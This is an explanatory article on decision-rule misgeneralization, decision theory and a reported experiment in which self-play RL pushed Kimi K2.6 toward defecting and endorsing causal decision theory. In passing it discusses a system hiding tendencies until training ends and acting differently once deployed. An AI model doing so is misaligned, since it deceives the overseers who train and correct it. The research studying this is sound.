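# How decision rules learned in training can misfire in new situations

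## What a learned decision rule is and how it can fail on new cases

In machine learning, a decision rule is whatever in a trained system turns a description of a situation into a choice. A program that sorts photographs has one, and so does a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) when it plays a bargaining game, whether or not it could state the rule. Developers usually run the system on many training cases, score what it does, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than writing the rule by hand.

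Misgeneralization occurs when a system that did well on its training cases fails on new ones. It is likely to arise in dealings with other agents. When an AI system decides whether to cooperate with a copy of itself, or whether to give in to an apparent threat, it can easily confuse the feature that makes a choice correct with a more visible feature that usually accompanies it.

### Cue and basis

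Feedback in training depends on what a system does. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on the language model Kimi K2.6, describes one form of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by graded trial and error. The training program collects a group of attempts at the same task and grades each one. It then makes below-average attempts less likely in future and above-average attempts more likely, along with any reasoning the model wrote to reach them, whether or not that reasoning was sound. Two rules that lead to the same choice in every training case therefore earn the same grades, and more grading of the same kind will not favour the right one.

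Most photographs of cows show them on grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows in such pictures but fail when the cow stands on a beach. The animal makes the answer "cow" correct, so it is the *basis* of the choice. The learned rule responds instead to the grass, which is its *cue*. As long as every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a rule that follows the cue scores as well as one that follows the basis.

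Testing a network on more images like those it trained on does not reveal that it has learned an unintended rule. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in the other corners, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the images showed that shape was the intended one.

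A rule can even be right on every possible case of the kind used in training and still fail on new ones. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to accept strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Only 01 and 0011 qualify among strings of at most four symbols, so a rule that accepts just those two is right on every string of that length or shorter but wrongly rejects 000111. A learner that prefers short descriptions may well choose that rule.

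The same ambiguity can affect goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals may produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralization, while capability misgeneralization is incompetent behaviour that serves no goal well.

### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees that a picture shows a cow if the animal is in it, but people disagree about what makes a choice correct when agents predict or resemble one another. The disagreement goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, leaves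 it empty otherwise, and then goes away.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, and no choice can change that. Let *q* be the probability that it is full. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, under CDT, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, and evidence of a good outcome has no value of its own.

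Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, counting the act itself as evidence about that outcome. An agent who takes one box learns that the million is very probably there, and can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who takes both learns that it very probably isn't, and can expect only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

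*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reaches EDT's answer by different reasoning. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. To predict the choice accurately, the predictor must have a good model of how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but both must give the same answer to the same sum. Likewise, if the agent's procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of it did too, so the box is full.

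The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would try to become someone who takes one box, and still maintain that taking both is rational once the boxes are on the table.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Human beings do not meet exact copies of themselves. Software easily can, because a successful program normally runs in many copies, as Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, observes. That makes the second standard problem the more practical one for AI. In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. In the twin version the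 other player is a copy of oneself. The note on Kimi uses these payoffs, with the player's own points first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **You defect** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates gives up one point so that the other player gains two. A language model receives the game as a short text. For instance, one prompt in the Kimi note describes two market vendors who must each post a price card before the fair opens, either keeping the standard price or slashing it. The model also reads that the other vendor is another instance of itself with the same prompt.

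CDT recommends defecting. The copy's choice does not depend causally on one's own, and defecting brings one extra point in either column. EDT recommends cooperating, provided that the other player is likely enough to choose the same way. If *p* is the probability of a match, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1
- defect: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − 2*p*

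Cooperation earns more than defection when *p* is above 0.75. With a perfect copy, cooperation earns 1 and defection earns 0. With a player who matches 80% of the time, the payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4, and with a player whose choice is independent and evenly split, they are 0 and 1.

FDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, since both players run the same procedure and so reach the same conclusion. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent stops cooperating when the other player does not share its decision function. For a partial link, the paper treats the other player as cooperating with some probability, such as 0.8, when the agent's own procedure outputs "cooperate".

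The two problems have the same structure. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that each twin faces a Newcomb problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the correspondence, but notes that some philosophers think the two puzzles differ significantly. If one point is added to every payoff above, the player faces an opaque box containing 2 points or nothing and a transparent box containing 1. The guaranteed point is half the size of the prize in the opaque box, whereas in Nozick's version the guaranteed amount is a thousandth of the prize. EDT therefore takes only the opaque box here if the match probability is above 75%, but in Nozick's version it would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

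EDT and FDT give the same answer on both problems, but they differ on what counts as a link between choices. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Standard EDT recommends against smoking, because choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. Under FDT, the correlation is merely statistical because the lesion does not compute or model anyone's decision.

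It is harder to say when two different systems compute the same decision. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, object that no one has yet explained, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know about such links. The term *linked choices* covers both cases where one agent's act is evidence about the other's and cases where both acts come from the same procedure. Neither act causes the other in either case.

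Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question on Newcomb's problem favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave another answer. Decision theorists lean much further towards two boxes, which is CDT's answer. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking two boxes, and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, for any predictor that could be built today. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the person's thoughts. Someone deciding could then not know whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled, so even CDT recommends one box.

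### Three rules that agree in training

Suppose a developer trains a system on prisoner's dilemmas, and the feedback favours cooperating with exact copies and defecting against unrelated programs. At least three rules fit this feedback. The first is to cooperate with players that seem similar, based on cues such as a shared name, a familiar writing style, or a similarity score (a number said to measure how alike the two players are). The second is to cooperate only with exact copies. The third is to cooperate when the players' choices are linked closely enough that cooperating leads to a better outcome, which is the basis for cooperation under EDT and FDT.

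| The other player | In training? | "Cooperate with anything that resembles me" | "Cooperate only with exact copies" | "Cooperate when our choices are linked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy reading the same prompt | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| An unrelated program that picks at random | Yes | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| A model with the same name and style that tosses a coin for its move | No | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
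| An updated version that reasons the same way and matches the system's choice 95 times in 100 | No | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| A model from another company, unlike the system in name and style, that works through the game by the same procedure | No | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

A developer can't tell from the first two rows which rule the system has learned. In each of the other rows, one rule gives a different answer from the other two. Against the coin-tosser, the resemblance rule loses a point on average. If EDT's calculations are right, cooperating with the updated version is worth 0.9 and defecting 0.1, so the exact-copy rule misses most of the benefit of cooperating. Both cues fail in the last row because the link is real but nothing on the surface shows it.

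A similar failure can occur with threats, outside the prisoner's dilemma. A threat announces harm that the speaker would have no reason to cause except to influence the listener. A system rewarded in training for refusing threats may learn to refuse anything worded as a condition, including a supplier's ordinary notice that deliveries will stop unless the customer pays.

Some of these failures are errors under every decision theory. Defecting against the coin-tosser is correct under CDT, EDT and FDT, because a coin toss is neither evidence about the system's choice nor produced by the same procedure as that choice. Turning down a supplier's fair terms is also a mistake under all three if the customer needs the goods and nobody is predicting or copying the customer's decision.

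Defecting against the updated version, by contrast, is a mistake under EDT and FDT but correct under CDT. Under CDT, every "cooperate" in the table is a mistake, including the one in the first row, so the exact-copy rule is the best of the three simply because it cooperates least often. An experimenter can mark a model down for cooperating with a coin-tosser without choosing between these theories, but marking it down for defecting against a near-copy assumes that CDT is wrong.

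## How training selects a decision rule and how far the rule spreads

The method used to compute rewards in reinforcement learning can unintentionally favour one decision theory over another. In games between copies of a system, the usual methods favour defection, the choice causal decision theory (CDT) prescribes. Researchers have tested one large language model to see whether such training also makes it favour CDT in other settings.

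### Rewards that depend on the policy

Suppose that in a trial, a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which days are which, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving does better because it causes fewer accidents. But once careful cars are common, other drivers learn that these cars avoid risks and start to cut them off. Careful driving is then much slower than it was in the trial and loses some of its safety benefit.

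*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce environments where the reward depends on the agent's policy (the probability of each action in each situation) as well as on its action. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are both such environments if the predictor or the copy responds to the agent's policy rather than to its particular choice.

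In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box holds 10 and the transparent box holds 5. On average:

- taking one box earns 10*p*
- taking both boxes earns 10*p* + 5
- the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5*p*

An agent that always takes one box therefore earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5. Yet at any given *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

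Bell and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of what each action earns and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent that starts at *p* = 0.9 finds that taking one box earns 9 and taking both earns 14, so it takes both more often. That lowers *p* and reduces the earnings from either choice, but taking both boxes still earns 5 more than taking one, all the way down to *p* = 0.

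They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*: every action it takes must be the best one available to an agent with that policy. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate and that it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty and taking it alone would earn nothing. If the agent always takes one box, the opaque box is full and taking both would earn 15 instead of 10, so that policy isn't ratifiable. The agent can therefore settle only on always taking both boxes, which earns half as much as always taking one.

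The same result applies when an agent plays against a copy of itself. A policy that both players follow is ratifiable exactly when neither could gain by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always defect.

An agent may also never settle on one choice. Bell and colleagues found that agents kept switching between moves in simulations of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. An agent that stops exploring can keep making a choice that earns less. One that always takes one box, for example, never discovers that taking both would earn more.

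A learner that compared whole policies would instead keep constant one-boxing, which earns 10, over constant two-boxing, which earns 5. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies of such learners usually found that they end up with the policy that does best by EDT's standard. The tendency towards CDT comes from comparing actions while holding the policy fixed.

Their proof doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action and which developers commonly use on language models. In the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, one reader extends the argument to these methods. In the reader's example, the reward is 10*p* − *x*, where *p* is the model's probability of taking one box, and *x* is 1 if it takes one box and 0 if it takes both. Every attempt in a batch comes from the same model, so only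 *x* differs between attempts. The two-boxing attempts therefore score one point higher, so each update lowers *p*.

### The overseer's decision theory

These arguments assume that the reward reflects what the agent actually earned. Sometimes an overseer, either a person or another AI model, assigns the reward instead, and may have to do so before anyone can see the outcome. Oesterheld shows that the overseer's decision theory can then replace the agent's.

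In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the agent's score depends only on the money if the overseer counts it afterwards. The agent's own decision theory then determines which choice it expects to score best. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the score has to be an estimate. An overseer who follows EDT will score taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, while an overseer who follows CDT will score taking both $1,000 higher than taking one. An agent that wants the highest score will therefore follow the overseer's theory, even if it would have chosen differently by its own.

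Once the agent has taken both boxes, a CDT overseer believes, as an EDT overseer would, that it probably has only $1,000. If she scores the agent by her best estimate of its winnings, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers a mistake. To reward two-boxing, she has to use estimates she knows are poor.

A comment on *Language models can be utility maximising agents* applies the point to a model that learns to predict how much utility will follow an observed action. A system that picks the action with the highest predicted utility seems to be an EDT agent, even if nobody chose EDT, because the predictions treat the action as evidence.

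Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a picture of the world and a decision theory, and doesn't model how the agent learns them. The experiment on Kimi concerns this learning, with rewards taken directly from the payoffs of a game.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

In August 2026, the Kimi note reported the results of training Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 prompts. Each prompt is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model reading the same text. Some tell a story, such as one about two captains deciding whether to limit their catch on a small lake. Others hardly look like games. One asks for a haiku and awards points according to whether each player's poem mentions a river. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

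At each of 70 training steps, the model answered every prompt 16 times, for a total of about 36,000 answers. The program scored each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers in its group. It used this average instead of pairing the answers off because pairing adds luck. In a group of four, the two cooperators might be paired with each other and the two defectors with each other, and cooperation would then score higher.

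Suppose 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate and 4 are to defect, with the payoffs given earlier (1 each for joint cooperation, 0 each for joint defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defects).

- A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 7/15, or about 0.47.
- A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.
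- The group mean is (12 × 7/15 + 4 × 1.6) / 16 = 0.75.

The program subtracts the mean from each score. Cooperating answers end up 0.28 below it and become less likely, while defecting answers end up 0.85 above it and become more likely. The next group will probably contain more defectors, and the same thing happens again:

| Cooperators in the group of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group mean |
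|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defectors score about 1.13 points more than cooperators in every mixed group. One point comes from the game's payoffs, since defecting earns one more point than cooperating against any opponent. The other 0.13 or so arises because no answer plays against itself, so a defector meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. The group's mean score falls in proportion to the share of cooperators, from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

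When all 16 answers agree, every score equals the mean and the program changes nothing. Universal cooperation is still unstable, because a single defector among 15 cooperators scores 2 while the others score 0.87, so training strengthens the first defection that appears. Training also suppresses a single cooperator among 15 defectors, since it scores −1.

One reader of the note argued that a training method which lowers its own average reward is broken. The reply was that each step improves the model against fixed opponents. The final model would outscore the original against the same opponent, but in training it plays copies of itself, which also change. Similarly, a chess program training against itself can win less often as it improves, if stronger play leads to more draws.

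The model's written reasoning changed along with its choices. In the prompt about two market vendors, the model works out at the first training step that cutting the price pays more whatever the other vendor does, but keeps the standard price because an identical model will reach the same conclusion. At step 35, it again keeps the standard price. At step 70, it still mentions that the other vendor is a copy that reasons identically, but it concludes that simultaneous choices can't influence each other and cuts the price.

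### How far the change spread

No training prompt asked for an opinion about decision theory, but training still changed which theory Kimi called correct. In a test that collected 1,000 answers, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before. When it named another theory, it usually chose FDT or a close relative, and seldom EDT.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark with 130 questions that test whether a model's answers agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT to CDT and 2 had moved the other way. Of the 24 questions whose answers moved to CDT, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games where joint cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating), and 3 were abstract. The change clearly reached problems unlike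 those in training. The benchmark is weaker evidence of a change in abstract opinion, since both answers that moved to EDT were also on abstract questions. The evidence for that change comes mainly from the open question.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the shift. The trained model still scored just under 90% on the benchmark's skill test, a small decline that was hardly distinguishable from chance variation.

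However, the wording of a question made a large difference. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with most of the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

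An early training run suggested that the model was becoming hostile to the forum LessWrong. One benchmark question mentions a survey in which LessWrong users favoured one-boxing by about nine to one, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. A model from that run chose CDT and called the forum's users "wannabe rationalists". Many more samples showed that CDT answers to this question had risen from 12% to 25%, but there was little sign of general hostility. The final model was less likely than the original to call LessWrong users systematically overconfident (58 times in 100, down from 80). Just over half of the original model's CDT answers contained a hostile remark, compared with just over a third after training. The remarks seem to come with arguing for CDT, which the trained model did more often.

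One commenter doubts that any of these questions reveals a settled preference, arguing that a model gives the answer it predicts the user will favour and that people who bring up FDT usually like it. This may explain why so many answers name FDT, but not why training changed the answers to identical questions. It does suggest that the size of the change depends on how the question is asked.

Mallen (2026), in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, had already argued that a reward-seeker would apply CDT beyond its training. A reward-seeker chooses whatever earns it the most reward in the current episode, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines as a set of actions that share one reward. If it gave up some reward in the hope that its copies in other episodes would do the same, it would score lower, and training would remove the tendency. A system with longer-term aims might hide such a tendency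 until training was over, but a reward-seeker has no reason to preserve it, because it aims only for reward in the current episode.

Mallen adds that a reward-seeker need not *endorse* CDT in discussion, because it might expect a reward for endorsing EDT. The Kimi experiment mostly measured what the model endorsed, and he made no prediction about that, so the experiment doesn't directly confirm his argument.

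Another rule would have earned the same grades in training as CDT. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a system could reason by FDT throughout and still defect in training, because it judges that its actions there give it no evidence about its surroundings. Once in use, it might find that its actions do give such evidence, and cooperate. Kimi's answers are some evidence against this in its own case, since the model came to favour CDT itself rather than a version of FDT with exceptions.

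### Whether defecting was a mistake

A commenter on the Kimi note who generally prefers FDT thinks that FDT, too, should probably recommend defection in this setting, and disagrees that training taught Kimi to make a mistake.

The way the program computes its updates offers some support. The prompts promise a point each for joint cooperation, but the program subtracts the group mean before it adjusts the model, so a group of 16 cooperators and a group of 16 defectors both end up with zero. A second commenter concluded that the model was really playing a zero-sum game. A system that cared only about its score relative to the group would gain nothing from joint cooperation and lose by cooperating in a mixed group. But subtracting the mean doesn't cause the defection. The authors explain that it reduces random noise and leaves the average direction of training unchanged, because defectors also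 have the higher raw scores.

The copies are also less closely linked than the word "copy" suggests, because two instances of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating but each makes its own random draw. If a model already knows that it cooperates 75% of the time, its choice is no evidence of what the other instance will choose. Cooperating then earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average and defecting earns 1.5, so defection is the better choice even under EDT.

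EDT's recommendation changes if the model is unsure how often it cooperates. A model that is certain it always makes the same choice, but doesn't know which, should cooperate. A model that considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely can infer only a two-thirds chance that the other instance will match its choice. That is below the 75% needed for cooperation at these payoffs, so EDT again recommends defecting.

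The comment on Redwood Research's blog describes a set-up with a stronger link, in which the program fixes the random draws so that both copies always make the same choice. Cooperators would then earn 1 and defectors 0, so ordinary training would favour cooperation. The commenter concedes that nobody trains models this way in practice.

Another complication is that half of the prompts award 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. If every copy cooperates with probability *p*, each earns 9*p* − 8*p*² on average. This average peaks at about 2.5 points when *p* = 9/16, compared with 1 point if all the copies always cooperate. Someone choosing a single policy for all the copies would therefore want them to defect often in these games. Four of the prompts also state that the model's choice has no direct effect on the other player's and that the two choices may differ, which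 encourages CDT reasoning.

Some defection is therefore defensible under all three theories. Constant defection is harder to defend outside CDT, because it earns the copies 0 in all 32 games, whereas they would earn 1 each by always cooperating.

Even if defection was right in training, that isn't a reason for the model to think better of CDT. Defecting answers got higher grades because of how the program scored them, which is no evidence for or against CDT. The commenter who defends defection still finds the change in opinion unsurprising, because CDT offers the most straightforward argument for defecting. Training reinforced that argument along with the choice to defect.

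### Rewarding the team

The pressure can reverse if the copies share their rewards. Suppose each player receives the sum of both players' points. Each then gets 2 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and 1 if only one cooperates. In the group of 12 cooperators and 4 defectors, a cooperator would average 26/15 points, or about 1.73, and a defector 0.8, so training would favour cooperation. In the games with the 10-point prize, each player would get 9 if only one cooperated, and training would push a large group towards cooperating 9 times in 16, which is also the rate that earns the copies the most points.

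Whether a model trained this way would move away from CDT is debatable. In a reply to Mallen, one reader argues that the way rewards are allocated already contains part of a decision theory, because a system that earns reward when its other instances do well will learn to cooperate as EDT recommends. Another reply maintains that shared rewards change only the incentives. With the payoffs just given, cooperating adds a point whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent would cooperate too. On both accounts the model cooperates in training, and its behaviour would differ between them only in a later game without shared rewards. The Kimi experiment doesn't settle this because it included no run with shared rewards.

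The missing comparison matters for commercial models. The researchers who ran the Kimi experiment think companies probably reward whole teams when they train a model to divide work among subagents (instances of the model that each handle part of a task). They also think it very unlikely that any company trains directly on twin prisoner's dilemmas. Other training with several agents might push towards CDT more weakly and with more noise, but there could be far more of it, and later training might easily override the effect. The researchers designed their experiment to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

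## Mistaking resemblance for linked choices

When Kimi trained on prisoner's dilemmas, the other player was always another instance of Kimi reading the same text. In use, an AI system will more often meet agents that are only partly like it, such as an updated version or a rival company's model trained on much of the same data. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) can both recommend cooperating with such an agent, but only if the likeness means the two agents' choices are linked. A rule that responds to the likeness itself will also cooperate when the choices are not linked. In 2026, researchers found that some language models cooperated based on similarity scores described as coming from dice rolls and coin tosses.

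### How strong the link has to be

Suppose that with probability *b* the other player does whatever the first player does. Otherwise the other player chooses independently, and cooperates with some probability *q*. With the payoffs used so far (1 each for joint cooperation, 0 each for joint defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defects), the first player can expect:

- from cooperating: *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (2*q* − 1)
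- from defecting: *b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2*q*

The difference is 2*b* − 1, so by EDT's standard cooperation is better when *b* exceeds 1/2. The difference doesn't depend on *q* because cooperating with an independent player loses one point however often that player cooperates. The earlier threshold of 75% was for the probability that the two choices match, which is higher than *b* because independent players also match some of the time.

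Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a theory of games on a similar number, *b*. If one player changes from a strategy that all the players follow, *b* is the probability that another player makes the same change. The theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0 and covers exact copies when *b* = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is joint cooperation when *b* is above 1/2 and joint defection when it is below. They offer the theory mainly as a description of how language models reason, and point out that a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who regards the similarity as only a correlation will defect at any value of *b*.

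A more general condition covers other payoffs and other kinds of link. Let *X* be 1 if the first player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let *Y* be the same for the other player. Cooperating costs a player *c* points, and a player gains *g* points when the other one cooperates. EDT then recommends cooperating when

*g* × [P(*Y* = 1 given *X* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 given *X* = 0)] > *c*

For choices with two options, the expression in square brackets equals the covariance of the two choices (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the first player's choice. The condition becomes

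Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*) > *c* / *g*

Here *c* is 1 and *g* is 2, so the left-hand side must exceed 1/2. In the example above, that side equals *b*. This version of the condition assumes that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does, which is true of this game but not of every prisoner's dilemma. The probabilities are the player's own, given everything it knows before it chooses. If a player is already certain what it will do, the variance of its choice is zero, and it can learn nothing about anyone else from that choice.

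EDT can recommend cooperating even when the link between the players' choices is weak, if the guaranteed gain from defecting is small enough relative to the prize that depends on the other player. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treats another person in the same predicament as an imperfect replica of oneself. He averages the probability that the replica's choice will match if one cooperates and the probability that it will match if one defects. EDT recommends cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the guaranteed gain to the prize. This gives the thresholds mentioned earlier of 75% for the game above and barely more than 50% when the guaranteed gain is a thousandth of the prize.

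Lewis himself would defect no matter how alike the players were. He adds that even EDT gives no reason to cooperate if they are alike only in tending to choose at random.

### Agreement without a link

Two agents that each cooperate 90% of the time and decide independently will both cooperate in 81% of games and both defect in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. That is above 75%, so it looks like enough. Putting 0.82 into the earlier formulas for matching players gives 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting.

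But those formulas assume that a match is equally likely whichever choice the player makes. Here a cooperator meets a match 90% of the time and a defector only 10% of the time, because the other agent cooperates at the same rate in either case. The payoffs are really:

- cooperate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- defect: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The covariance is zero, and Lewis's average is 50%, which is no better than chance. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting.

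Researchers who compare language models face the same difficulty. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out, two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. They describe a standard correction, which takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that there could be:

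*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two players who cooperate equally often, *k* works out to be exactly the covariance divided by the variance. EDT's condition for cooperating in this game is therefore that *k* is above 1/2, and the agreement rate that satisfies it depends on how often the players cooperate:

| How often each player cooperates | Agreement by chance | Agreement above which cooperating pays |
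|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 58% | 79% |
| 90% | 82% | 91% |
| 99% | 98.02% | 99.01% |

An 82% agreement rate between two players is a good reason to cooperate if each cooperates half the time, but no reason if each cooperates 90% of the time, because independent choices would then agree just as often. A similarity score that reports only the agreement rate is the same in both cases.

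Choices can be statistically dependent without coming from a shared decision procedure. One program might cooperate on warm days and another on sunny days. Over a year their choices would be correlated, so an observer who saw one could make a fair guess at the other. The programs still compute different things, so under FDT their choices aren't linked. They may not be linked under EDT either, because an agent in the first program's position would already know the temperature, and its own choice would give it no further evidence about the sky.

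Yudkowsky and Soares call the link that matters to FDT *subjunctive dependence*. It could hold even between two species that independently developed and adopted the same decision theory.

Different language models have a good deal in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both answered wrongly, so knowing the right answer can't explain why they agreed. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between them. The overlap was greater among more accurate models.

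Two such models would therefore plausibly often make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and for shared reasons. But these figures can't be used as the ratio that EDT needs. Two models that always defect also agree perfectly, yet if one of them knows that both always defect, it learns nothing about the other's choice from its own defection.

### Nine models and a similarity score

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested how language models respond when told that another player resembles them. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with each payoff above raised by one point, and was instructed to maximise its own points. The researchers told it that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They defined the percentage as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem.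 They also told it that both agents were independently maximising their points and had the same information.

The similarity score in this first experiment was a number written into the prompt, not a measurement. The researchers arrived at the wording after models interpreted an earlier version in at least three incompatible ways. That version gave only the percentage by which the model resembled its opponent. Some models took it as a general resemblance, some as the chance that their answers were correlated, and some as the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution.

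With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the nine models behaved as follows:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
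| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back down to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning suggests why. Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they differed on what would happen otherwise. Most often they assumed that the other player would then reason independently and defect, which makes cooperating the better choice above 50%. In a few cases they assumed that the other player would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. Claude, for example, calculated at a score of 80% that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, which is right only on the second assumption. Because the scores moved in steps of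 ten percentage points, models should start cooperating at 60% under the first assumption and at 80% under the second, which are the two ends of the range in which they switched.

In two excerpts from Kimi's reasoning at a score of exactly 50%, Kimi found that cooperating and defecting had the same expected value. It cooperated in one case and defected in the other because that seemed safer.

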